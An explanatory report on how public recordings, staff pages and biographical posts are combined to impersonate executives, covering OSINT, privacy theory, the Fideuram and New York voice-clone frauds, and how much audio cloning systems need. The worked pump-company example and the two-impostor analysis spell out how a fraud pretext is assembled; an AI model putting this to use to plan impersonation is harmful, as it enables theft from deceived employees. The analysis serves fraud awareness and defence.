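# How public recordings, profiles and staff data are used to impersonate people

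## What is public about a person, and what an impersonator needs

Impersonation fraud is posing as a particular person, such as a manager, a relative or an official, to get money, information or access from somebody who trusts that person. Until recently, a fraudster impersonating someone by voice had to be a good mimic or pick a victim who did not know the voice well. Voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them, has removed much of that difficulty. Similar software does the same for faces on video.

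Recordings suitable for impersonation can be found on conference organisers' video pages, company investor sites and podcast feeds. Many of the facts that make an impersonator's call believable are in similarly ordinary places. People and companies publish this material for good reasons, and most of it never hurts anyone.

### Open-source intelligence

Investigators use the term open-source intelligence, or OSINT, for information about a person or organisation that is gathered from material anyone may lawfully see and analysed for a purpose.

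The last few words of that definition matter most. In *The rise of open-source intelligence*, Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025) distinguish raw public information from OSINT, using photographs of destroyed tanks in Ukraine as an example. Someone who reposts such a picture with a link to its source has passed on information, while an analyst who checks where it came from, works out what it means and sends the answer to somebody who needs it has produced intelligence. A company's staff page is likewise raw information until someone goes through it to find out who can authorise a payment.

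Block (2023), in *The long history of OSINT*, traces the first public use of the phrase "open-source intelligence" in the intelligence literature to a 1990 article by Robert Steele, a former officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency. The practice is much older. Block finds methodical examples in the American Civil War, though many histories start with the BBC Monitoring Service, which Britain set up in 1939 in response to radio broadcasting. One Confederate general recalled in his memoirs that the Northern daily papers had proved more reliable than counts of Union troops arriving in Washington. The papers also reported which brigade and division the new arrivals joined. By tabulating these notices, none of which gave the army's total strength, his side "always knew quite accurately the strength of the enemy's army".

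### Four kinds of public material

*The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025), a law article on the automated copying of web pages, lists some of what is online about ordinary people: social media posts from the mundane to the intimate, photos and videos of nearly every activity, news reports, comment threads, and staff biographies on organisations' websites. Sorting this material into four groups helps in studying impersonation.

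Recorded speech includes conference talks, podcasts, interviews and earnings calls, in which a listed company's executives present results to investors and take questions. Many companies leave recordings of these calls on their websites. Such recordings are convenient for an imitator because one person often talks for minutes at a stretch and the publisher has already identified the speaker.

Images and video show a person's face and often their surroundings, such as an office, a badge or colleagues standing together. A filmed talk counts as both video and recorded speech.

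Biographical traces are facts about a person's life outside work, such as family, travel, schools attended and hobbies. People post many of these themselves. Others come from a school newsletter, a running club's results page or a cousin's wedding album.

Organisational data covers job titles, reporting lines, suppliers and current deals. Companies publish it in annual reports, press releases, job advertisements and customer stories, mostly to inform investors and attract buyers and recruits.

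Much of this material comes from someone other than the person it describes. In *Profiling for Pennies*, a computer-science paper on what strangers can piece together about people, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call universities, employers and community groups "unwitting enablers". These organisations publish to promote, inform or keep an archive. No single page looks sensitive to them, and they are reluctant to delete old ones.

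A person's exposure is what a stranger can learn or infer about them from public material, including recordings of their voice and face. People who count only the facts they have deliberately stated will underestimate their exposure, because a stranger can infer much more. For example, Chen and colleagues reproduce a blog post whose writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The writer gives neither a city nor an age, but a reader can estimate both, because a hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne and the series dates from the early 1990s.

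### Likeness, pretext and a way in

An impersonator needs up to three things: a likeness, a pretext and a way to reach the target. A likeness is a person's recognisable voice or face, real or synthetic. A pretext is the invented situation that makes the request seem reasonable. Reaching the target requires knowing whom to contact and having a number, address or account to do it with.

The finance director of an invented company, a listed maker of industrial pumps, speaks for about fifteen minutes on each quarterly results call, and the company posts the recording. A trade association hosts a video of her on a panel. The company's leadership page has her portrait and career history. A press release announces that the company has agreed to buy a Danish competitor and expects to complete the purchase in the spring. A job advertisement for an accounts manager says the post reports to the group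 financial controller, whose professional profile gives his name. The contact page has a switchboard number. Last week the finance director posted a photograph from an airport, on her way to a conference in Singapore.

An impersonator can take her likeness from the results call and the panel video. The press release and the airport photograph provide true details for a pretext. A large transaction is under way, and colleagues would expect its details to be confidential. She is also several time zones away, which would explain an unfamiliar number or a call at an odd hour. The job advertisement and the controller's profile identify someone who can probably move money, and the impersonator can try to reach him through the switchboard.

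Recordings and video mainly supply the likeness, biographical traces mainly supply the pretext, and organisational data supplies both pretext and reach. These roles can overlap. A video can also show what the boardroom looks like, and in a fraud on a family, where there is no organisation chart, a relative's posts may have to provide all three. In this example, though, the organisational data matters more than the recordings, because a perfect copy of the director's voice is of little use to someone who does not know that the controller exists.

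None of these pages gives the controller's direct line, how much money he can release on his own authority, what he and the director call each other, or whether they ever settle payments by phone. A caller has to guess these details or avoid them, and a wrong guess can end the attempt.

Not every impersonation needs a likeness as well as a pretext and a way to contact the target. In the Hewlett-Packard scandal of 2006, private investigators working for the computer company rang telephone companies and posed as the people whose call records they wanted, relying on details such as Social Security numbers to pass. They did not need a likeness because the clerks who answered had presumably never heard the real customers speak.

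### The person imitated and the person deceived

How good a likeness has to be therefore depends on the listener, which is one reason to distinguish the person imitated from the person deceived. In the pump company, the impersonator imitates the finance director to deceive the controller. Some information about both is public, and the impersonator uses each person's information differently.

An impersonator mainly needs the director's voice and face, and anything in her public life that would explain an unusual request. Public information about the controller lets a stranger find him, learn what he is able to do and guess whom he obeys. The impersonator does not need a recording of him. The controller could avoid social media altogether and still be an excellent target, because a job advertisement he did not write shows that he reports directly to the director.

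People who publish less therefore gain only limited safety for themselves. If the director takes down every video of herself, she protects the controller and the company's money more than she protects herself. The controller can make himself harder to find by deleting his profile, but videos of her remain public. Neither of them controls the press release. The person imitated often loses nothing directly and learns of the fraud only afterwards, and so may have the least reason to think about the recordings, even though they matter most.

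How good an imitation must be also depends on how well the listener knows the voice. A controller who speaks to the director every morning knows her voice much better than a new clerk in a foreign subsidiary who has heard her only on company broadcasts. The clerk may have only public recordings to compare an imitation with, so one that sounds like the director on a results call would sound right to him.

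### Public, leaked and bought

Details missing from the public pages may well be in a stolen customer database or on a list that somebody sells. In principle, public, leaked and purchased data are distinct. Public material is what anyone may lawfully see. Leaked or stolen data has left its holder's control without permission. Purchased data comes from a seller, often a data broker, which is a company that collects and sells personal data about people it has no direct relationship with.

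Professionals disagree on which of these count as OSINT. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, includes commercially available information in its definition in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, so data an agency has bought can count as open. An academic definition that Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi discuss also includes commercial information, provided the user obtained it legally. They point out that in some countries this condition could exclude stolen data posted online. Yet OSINT practitioners often use such "grey" data, including material released without authorisation.

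Public, purchased and stolen data are also hard to tell apart in practice. Once someone copies a leaked file to an open website, a visitor may have no way of knowing that it was stolen. Solove and Hartzog describe an industry that scrapes websites for hire and sells the results, so some purchased data was already public. A fraud also seldom leaves a record of the caller's research. If the caller knew the controller's mobile number, it might have come from a conference attendance list, a broker or a breach five years earlier. Knowing something true is therefore weak evidence that the caller found it on a public page, but accounts of real frauds often don't distinguish between the two.

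### Aggregation

Aggregation means combining scattered facts, each harmless alone, into a profile that reveals more than any one source. It can be done with public pages alone, without stolen data. The Confederate general's table of regiments was aggregation, and so is the reading of the pump company's pages above. The airport photograph and the press release are each harmless, but together they establish that the executive in charge of a large payment is out of the building.

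In a 2006 article, the American law professor Daniel Solove treated aggregation as a privacy problem in its own right. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a web summary by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, quotes the core of his definition: "A piece of information here or there is not very telling." Solove added that pieces begin to form a portrait when they are combined.

US law has mostly been slow to accept this. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, criticises what he calls the secrecy paradigm, the view that information stops being private once it has been exposed to the public in any way. *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about a request for compiled criminal histories, was a rare early exception. The individual entries might already have been open to inspection in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Supreme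 Court recognised a privacy interest in the compilation because a diligent search of all those files is very different from a computerised summary in one place. The court reasoned similarly in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) about long-term records of a person's movements, even though the movements were in public.

The 1989 argument was that scattered records gave people some protection because collecting them was slow and dull. Search engines removed much of that work, and software that profiles people automatically is removing more of it. Getting the profile right is still difficult, because public pages contradict one another, mix up people with the same name and go out of date. A page may, for example, list a controller who has since changed jobs.

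### The setting in which information was shared

The best-known explanation of why someone might object to a profile compiled entirely from public pages, even before any fraud takes place, is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum, an American scholar of technology and privacy, introduced the idea to legal scholarship in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, information is subject to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, and those norms still apply once other people have it, even if the person shared it in public.

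*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it passes from one party to another. In the paper's medical example, patients expect a doctor to keep their details confidential and accept that the doctor may consult a specialist. They would be dismayed to learn that the doctor had sold the same details to a marketing company, because the sale changes both the recipient and the transmission principle.

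The results call fits this scheme. The company is the sender, investors are the recipients, and the purpose is to let them judge the business. Someone who takes the recording to copy the finance director's voice is using it for an entirely different purpose. The type of information is harder to identify, because nobody on the call thinks of the sound of her voice as something the company is disclosing along with the figures. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, raises a related difficulty about bare GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning in themselves and so may not be covered by norms about meaningful kinds of information.

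Public opinion gives the theory some support, though it is mixed. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to obtain different kinds of information about someone. They rated inferred facts as more invasive than plainly stated ones, and conclusions assembled from several sources as more invasive still. When asked whether looking into public information was an invasion of privacy at all, they gave answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The sample is small, but the result suggests that people object more firmly to the finished profile than to the act of looking up the information.

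Critics reply that such intuitions are too unstable to rely on. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes the theory's two-step procedure for new technologies. An analyst first finds a familiar setting that resembles the new one and asks whether the flow of information respects the familiar setting's norms. If it does not, the analyst asks whether general moral and political considerations, or the purposes of the setting, might still justify it. Several earlier critics complained that conscientious people could follow these steps and reach different answers. Diamantis adds that in court this uncertainty would favour companies with large legal budgets over the individuals whose data they hold.

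That objection matters little in the case of the fraudster, whose purpose is wrong under any theory, but it is stronger for people who handle the material earlier. A journalist who compiles the same pages on the finance director to examine the Danish takeover also moves them out of their original setting, and most people would accept that. A data broker who compiles them for anyone who will pay is much harder to judge, because the broker may not know what the buyer wants them for.

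## The Fideuram fraud and the New York indictment

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, arranged transfers of about €95 million to foreign accounts. He believed that the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, the banking group that owns Fideuram, had asked for the transfers and that a lawyer he knew was handling the deal behind them, but neither man was involved.

The fraud became public in September, when the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera* described the prosecutors' inquiry. Other outlets mostly retold *Corriere*'s account, so their agreement on a detail adds little evidence for it.

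### How the money left the bank

The fullest retelling, Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), begins with a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers totalling close to €100 million so that the group would not miss a financial deal abroad, and hinted at technical problems that stopped Intesa from paying directly. According to Il Post, that amount was normal for such an operation, and Fideuram, which manages about €450 billion, could easily afford it.

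A caller then posed as the managing partner of an international law firm's Italian practice and offered to act as intermediary. The chairman knew the real lawyer personally and thought he recognised his voice. He then received emails that seemed to come from the law firm and listed the companies and accounts to pay. He asked Fideuram's finance director to start the transfers, most of which went to China and Hong Kong.

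In these accounts, the impersonators deceived the chairman, who passed their request on to the finance director as his own. The finance director never dealt with an impostor, and if he had rung the chairman to check the instruction, the chairman would have confirmed it.

The accounts differ on the timing and, more importantly, on the first contact. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti* (2026) reports that the money left within a few hours, while La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a report in the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, describes the first contact as a WhatsApp call in an artificial voice instead of a written message. If that is right, the fraudsters may have cloned the chief executive's voice as well as the lawyer's. But the summary is only a few lines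 long and may have confused the message with the lawyer's call.

### What the bank recovered

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had gone. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), a bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million. Milan prosecutors worked with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank. A judge ordered its seizure.

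Most reports put the missing sum at €36 million or "at least" that much, and say the fraudsters have already converted it into cryptocurrency. A second il Giornale article, *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing, although its summary line gives €35 million. *Il Fatto Quotidiano* gives €39 million and *La Stampa* gives €39.5 million.

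The higher figures fit the itemised recoveries slightly better. Subtracting €39.5 million missing and €13 million seized from €95 million leaves €42.5 million, which matches "more than €40 million" from China. If only €36 million were missing, the Chinese bank must have returned about €46 million, or Fideuram must have recovered money elsewhere too. But the €95 million is rounded, so this arithmetic can't establish which figures are right.

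Prosecutors have one named suspect. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) warns that the name may belong to a false identity. The chairman is not under investigation. He resigned on 12 March, and the official announcement gave personal reasons.

Milan prosecutors are also investigating frauds on two other banks. At one, a manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026, and investigators traced part of the money to Barcelona. The other, a smaller bank, lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. The second il Giornale article says voice cloning is central to both cases and that prosecutors have not linked the three inquiries.

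Businessonline.it's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) is more careful. It describes the €24 million fraud as using emails from an account that seemed to belong to a colleague, and notes that not every source attributes a cloned voice to every case. It adds that nobody has officially confirmed the larger bank's name, though some newspapers have printed one. The two cases are therefore reasonable evidence that fraudsters are impersonating colleagues to Italian bankers, but weak evidence about how often they clone voices.

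### Where the fraudsters could have found their material

The Fideuram fraud required a likeness, a pretext and a way to reach the chairman. Public material could have supplied much of this, but none of the reports shows that it did.

| What the fraudsters used | Could public material supply it? | Other possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| Names and positions of the chairman, chief executive and lawyer | Yes, from company and law-firm websites | None needed |
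| A way to reach the chairman on WhatsApp | Seldom, since few executives publish a mobile number | A data broker, a stolen address book, an acquaintance |
| A story about a deal abroad | Partly, since the group's structure is public and the deal was invented | Inside knowledge of how the group makes payments |
| A sum that would not look odd | Partly, since accounts show a bank's size but not its routine transfers | An insider, or a guess |
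| The chairman's acquaintance with the lawyer | Possibly, from event programmes, photographs or news of past deals | Stolen messages, an insider, or luck |
| The lawyer's voice | Possibly, from interviews, conferences or company videos | A recorded phone call or a voice message |
| Emails resembling the law firm's | Partly, since names and logos are public | Any genuine email from the firm |

The fraudster may not have needed research to find a lawyer the chairman knew. The head of a large law firm's Italian practice and the chairman of a large private bank are likely to have met, so a fraudster who picked any prominent business lawyer had a fair chance of picking an acquaintance. Impersonating an acquaintance was also risky, because the chairman may well have had the lawyer's number and could have called him.

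Neither Il Post nor il Giornale reports any finding by investigators about how the fraudsters obtained this lawyer's voice. Il Post says only that recordings of prominent people can be found online. The source could plausibly be a recording of one of his talks or an earlier phone call to his office.

The evidence that the fraudsters used cloning software is also weaker than the headlines suggest. The real lawyer was not involved, so somebody imitated him, and the chairman found the imitation convincing. Il Post cites *Corriere*'s reconstruction for the claim that the imitators used AI, and mentions no recording or technical analysis of the call. A skilled mimic on a poor line could perhaps have fooled the chairman, particularly if he was already expecting to hear from a lawyer. Cloning is still more likely, because few gangs would have a member who could imitate a particular lawyer well enough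 to convince someone who knew him.

The reports agree that the fraudsters copied the voice of the lawyer, who worked for neither Fideuram nor Intesa. If they copied it from public recordings, Fideuram could have done nothing about those recordings. Removing every video of the two companies' own executives would not have protected the lawyer's voice.

### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a similar but much wider scheme. The US Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), says that police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the men between June and September and that extradition requests are pending. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for technology that news reports call AI. Everything in the indictment is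 an allegation, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

Prosecutors allege that the group took more than $129 million. According to the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often approaching accounting departments. An employee would receive an email that appeared to come from the company's chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The group would then arrange a phone or video call and use AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and gave the payment instructions.

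The indictment includes one attempt that failed. According to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site Ynet, an employee of a New York investment firm received such a request in October 2024, along with a demand to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson does not say what made the department suspicious. It may have helped that its staff were reviewing a payment and had not spent time on the phone with a persuasive impostor.

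*Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI incidents, lists the losses that prosecutors itemise for six victims. They range from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company and add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

The six losses average about $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about two dozen victims would account for the $129 million. With at least two thousand targets, the scheme would have worked on about one in a hundred, or fewer if "thousands" means many more than two thousand. The six may not be typical, so the number of victims could be quite different, but the scheme evidently failed with most of the companies it approached.

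A group that approaches thousands of companies cannot spend weeks researching each one. For a first email, it needs the name of a chief executive and a way to contact someone in accounts, the sort of facts companies publish about themselves. It could wait to copy a voice until an employee had replied. This is an inference from the scale of the alleged scheme. According to Bot Mutiny, the press release does not explain how the imitation worked or identify the technology, so the case does not establish that the defendants used public recordings.

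No source connects the New York defendants with the Fideuram fraud. The resemblance between the two cases is weak evidence of a connection, because posing as an executive to obtain a confidential payment is an old method. The first il Giornale article describes earlier frauds on large Italian companies, including one that cost the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million, and presents the cloned voice as the feature that distinguishes the Fideuram case.

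### Why a second impersonated person helps

In both cases the target heard from someone posing as a chief executive and then from someone posing as a lawyer. Adding the lawyer complicates the fraud and gives the target another person to suspect, but it also strengthens the pretext in several ways.

Most obviously, the lawyer seems to confirm the story. Suppose an employee thinks that a genuine confidential deal would almost always involve a lawyer who knows about it, and that a fraudster could produce a convincing lawyer only one time in ten. Hearing from the lawyer should then multiply her odds that the request is genuine by about ten. If she first thought the request equally likely to be real or fake, she is now about 90% sure that it is real.

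Her reasoning is sound, but the one-in-ten figure is wrong. A group that can pose as a chief executive can usually pose as a lawyer too, so the lawyer's appearance is almost no evidence that the request is genuine. In the New York scheme, the false executive introduced the lawyer, so an employee who rang the lawyer to check was ringing the fraudsters. A callback check avoids this because it confirms the request on a number or channel already on file, rather than one supplied by the person making the request.

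The lawyer also makes an instruction not to tell colleagues sound like ordinary professional caution, because employees know that takeovers are confidential and that lawyers insist on secrecy. Those colleagues are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that one defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls, with language meant to persuade employees not to discuss them with colleagues.

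Using two characters also limits what each has to know. An impostor who plays the chief executive on a half-hour call will eventually be asked something about the company that they can't answer. If the supposed executive makes a short call and leaves the details to a lawyer, the employee also has less time to notice a flaw in the voice. The supposed lawyer can know little about the company's affairs without arousing suspicion, because a real outside lawyer would also know little about them.

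The two cases differ in whose voice had to be convincing. In the New York scheme, the employee might have known the chief executive's voice but had probably never spoken to the lawyer. Prosecutors say the group used technology to imitate lawyers as well as executives, but a confident manner and a script might have been enough to fool someone who had never heard the real lawyer. At Fideuram, the chairman knew the lawyer, so the fraudsters needed to copy the lawyer's voice. In most accounts, they needed only a written message to impersonate the chief executive.

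### A business partner's voice in Switzerland

Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF, describes a fraud reported in January 2026. Fraudsters imitated the voice of a business partner trusted by an entrepreneur in the canton of Schwyz. They called the entrepreneur repeatedly over two weeks, and he transferred several million Swiss francs to an account in Asia. He discovered the fraud only after making several payments.

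Two weeks of calls were probably a harder test for the imitation than a single call. The entrepreneur presumably knew his partner's voice well, and each conversation gave him another chance to notice something odd or to mention something the caller should have known. But the calls also gave the fraudsters time to learn from him. A caller who hears about a delayed shipment on Monday can ask about it on Thursday, and will sound better informed than he could from public research alone.

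The report does not say where the fraudsters found the voice or how they knew that the two men did business together. A company register or press release could reveal such a partnership. Recordings may be harder to find, because business partners are often private people who give few interviews. If there were no public recordings of this partner, the fraudsters must have obtained his voice another way, perhaps from a phone call or voice message.

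### How large and how common

The sums in these cases are large for a single fraud but small compared with total losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive, supplier or other business contact, usually by email, to divert a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, recorded about $2.77 billion in such losses in its annual report for 2024. The alleged New York total is less than 5% of that one-year figure, even though it built up over roughly two years and includes victims outside the United States.

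The 2024 losses were reported in about 21,400 complaints, an average of roughly $129,000 each. The smallest of the six itemised losses in the New York case is about twenty times that average. Fraudsters who imitate executives on calls may aim for larger payments, or only the largest cases may reach prosecutors and newspapers. Either way, Fideuram, New York and the 2024 video-call fraud on the engineering firm Arup are a poor guide to the typical loss.

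The FBI's totals for 2024 do not show how much of this fraud involved a cloned voice or face. The tables sort complaints by type of crime, such as ransomware or investment fraud, and AI is not one of the types. Even a separate count of AI-related complaints would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on what victims noticed. Victims who never realise that a voice was artificial will report an ordinary impersonation, while some who were fooled by a human mimic may blame AI out of embarrassment.

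Companies that sell fraud detection often fill this gap with growth rates, which are poor evidence of how common the fraud is. A seller can count only the calls its own software examines. If a company flags ten of one million calls as fake in one year, then wins new customers and flags fifty of five million the next, it can truthfully advertise a 400% rise in fake calls, although the proportion of fakes has not changed. Adjusting the software to flag more calls would have a similar effect, and when the starting number is tiny, even a few extra calls produce a large percentage increase.

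Publicity about large frauds can also raise these figures. Biometric Update describes an American insurer that strengthened its defences after news of the Hong Kong video-call fraud and added software from the detection company Pindrop to its call centre. When a famous case brings in new customers, the seller examines more calls and will probably find more fakes, even if fraud has not increased. An insurer's call centre is also a poor guide to risks like Fideuram's, because the fraudsters in that case contacted a bank chairman on WhatsApp and by phone, and call-centre software would not have monitored those conversations.

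Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026) reports a 76% rise in digital fraud, citing an Italian banking federation. The federation has nothing to sell, but its figure doesn't show whether voice cloning increased, because digital fraud also includes the use of stolen card numbers and fake websites.

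## How much recorded speech a voice clone needs

None of the reports on the Fideuram fraud establishes where the fraudsters got the lawyer's voice. His published talks are almost the only plausible source if a clone needs an hour of clean speech, but one phone call to his office could have been enough if it needs only a few seconds. Warnings about voice fraud often give a figure of three seconds, which is about right for making a voice recognisable but too low for copying the way a person talks.

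### How a system copies a voice it has never heard

Older speech software learned a single voice from many hours of studio recordings. A modern cloning system first learns from thousands of voices and can then imitate a new one from a short sample, with no further training. The best-documented early example is VALL-E, which Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft described in January 2023 in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people.

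The system works with digital recordings that contain 24,000 numbers per second, too many to predict one at a time, so it first uses a compression program, or codec, to replace them with 75 frames per second. Each frame holds eight codes, and each code points to an entry in a table of 1,024 patterns. A three-second sample therefore becomes 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes. The first code in each frame captures the broad character of the sound, including much of what identifies the speaker, and the other seven add increasingly fine detail.

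The system also needs a representation of the speaker. VALL-E places the sample's codes before the speech it generates. Other systems use a separate network to reduce the sample to a fixed-length list of numbers, often about two hundred, which should stay much the same whatever the person is saying.

To generate new words, the system converts a written sentence into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and predicts the codes that should follow, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Each prediction depends on the sentence, the sample and the codes produced so far. In the training recordings, a passage nearly always continued in the voice that began it, so the most likely continuation is in the sample's voice. The codec then turns the predicted codes back into sound.

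A voice-cloning system can do a lot with a few seconds of speech because it has already learned English, and how people breathe and pause, from other speakers. The sample only has to indicate what kind of voice to produce. The system guesses the rest, so a clone may pronounce a word in a way the real person never would. The guesses are likely to be worse for a voice unlike any in the training data.

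### Measuring a likeness

Researchers usually score a clone by its speaker similarity, which is the cosine between two voice representations. A network converts a real recording and a cloned one into lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the score is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so only their direction matters.

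Suppose a network described each voice with three numbers and gave (2, 1, 2) for a real recording of the pump company's finance director and (1, 2, 2) for a clone. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. A stranger's voice at (2, −2, 1) would score 4/9, or about 0.44, against the same recording. Scores range from −1 to 1.

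A score of 0.89 does not mean the clone would fool 89% of listeners, and scores from different networks are not comparable. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used one network to pair each speaker with the most similar-sounding stranger, and these pairs averaged 0.6. VALL-E's clones averaged 0.58 against the real speakers on a different network. If the scales were the same, the clones would have been less like the real speakers than those strangers were like each other, which is hard to believe given how highly listeners rated the clones.

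The score is also only a rough guide to how similar voices sound to people. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 versions of such networks with listeners' ratings of how alike different speakers sounded. A correlation of 1 would mean that a network ranked the pairs exactly as the listeners did. With networks of ordinary size, the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.50, and the networks that were best at telling speakers apart were no closer to human judgement than the rest. These networks learn to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, whereas assessing a clone means judging how closely an imitation resembles the real voice.

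### Where "three seconds" comes from

The VALL-E paper made the three-second figure famous, but Wang and colleagues credit two papers from 2018 with good results from samples of that length, for speakers like those in the training data. Their own contribution was to do this for speakers who were not in the training data.

The text-to-speech model VALL-E used three seconds of an audiobook reader's speech to say a different sentence in that voice. The clones scored 0.58 for similarity, compared with 0.75 for two genuine recordings of the same reader and 0.34 for the best earlier system. Six native speakers also rated the likeness of clones of 40 readers on a five-point scale, giving the clones an average of 4.38 and genuine recordings 4.5.

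So the evidence supported the claim for audiobooks, but less strongly for a second collection of recordings by speakers with varied accents, where the clones averaged 3.81 for likeness and the genuine recordings 4.29. The system also garbled, dropped or repeated words. Speech-recognition software got 5.9% of the words wrong in cloned audiobook speech and 2.2% in the originals.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether a clone could deceive anyone. Their raters did not know the speakers, knew they were judging a likeness, and heard short sentences that had not passed through a telephone line. Three seconds was a setting the researchers chose, not a threshold below which cloning fails, and the likeness improved when they used five and ten seconds.

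*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a popular claim that three seconds of audio can give an 85% match to the original voice. An "85% match" could be a cosine similarity of 0.85, a cloning product's own rating or the share of listeners who were fooled. These are very different measures, so the number is of little use unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

Systems have improved a good deal since 2023. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes VALL-E's successor as the first system of its kind to match human speech. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) compares a dozen recent systems on a standard test of imitating a speaker from a short sample. On the English part, they score about 0.67 to 0.77 for similarity, with word errors of 1% to 3%. The comparison with 0.58 is rough because the test sentences differ from Microsoft's, but both teams scored similarity with versions of the same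 network, so the gain is probably real.

### What more audio improves

Several teams have varied the sample length while keeping the system the same. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (Turetzky and Adi, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for judging public exposure because its samples came from ordinary online videos instead of studio recordings. Turetzky and Adi compared the clones with other real sentences by the same speaker, so a system could not score well just by reproducing the sample.

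*RSE-TTS* (2026) reports a test on 30 speakers with samples of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds. The clones' similarity to the real voices rose with each increase in sample length, and by 24 seconds it had improved for all 30 speakers. The three-second score probably overstates what the system can do with so little speech, because the system also received a second description of each voice that always came from the full 24 seconds. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 37 Chinese and English speakers with samples of 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

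| Test | Similarity with a short sample | Similarity with a longer sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, varied accents | 0.38 at 3 seconds | 0.48 at 10 seconds |
| Turetzky and Adi, online videos, three systems | 0.52 to 0.56 at 3 seconds | 0.62 to 0.66 at 10 seconds |
| *RSE-TTS*, 30 speakers | 0.38 at 3 seconds | 0.57 at 24 seconds |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues, 37 speakers | Nearly level from 30 seconds | Nearly level up to 30 minutes |

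The rows used different networks and recordings, so scores can be compared only within a row. Together, the rows suggest that likeness improves quickly over the first ten seconds of recorded speech, more slowly up to about thirty, and hardly at all after that. Part of the early improvement comes from how likeness is measured. In the Microsoft test, scores for genuine recordings of the same people also rose, from 0.55 to 0.62, as the sample they were compared with grew from three seconds to ten. A longer sample gives the network a steadier description of the speaker, whether or not the clone is any better.

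The choice of sample can matter nearly as much as its length. In one system that Turetzky and Adi tested, a random three-second clip gave a similarity of 0.56 and a random ten-second clip gave 0.65. The best three-second clip from the same recording, found by trying them all, gave 0.63. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from longer samples and concludes that clean, natural speech matters more than duration. A results call or a podcast is long and usually clean, so it is likely to contain several good samples.

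Likeness is only one part of a convincing imitation, and extra audio does much less for some of the others.

**Naturalness**, meaning whether the speech sounds like a person, depends mostly on the system. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated the naturalness of clones at 4.03 out of 5 when made from two-second samples and 4.19 when made from eight-second samples, a difference not much larger than the margins of error. Making a clone sound more natural can also make it sound less like the speaker. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes two rival systems that get very few words wrong but turn every sample into a clean, studio-like voice that is less like the real speaker's. The paper's own system copies the recording's flaws along with the voice, and gets more words wrong.

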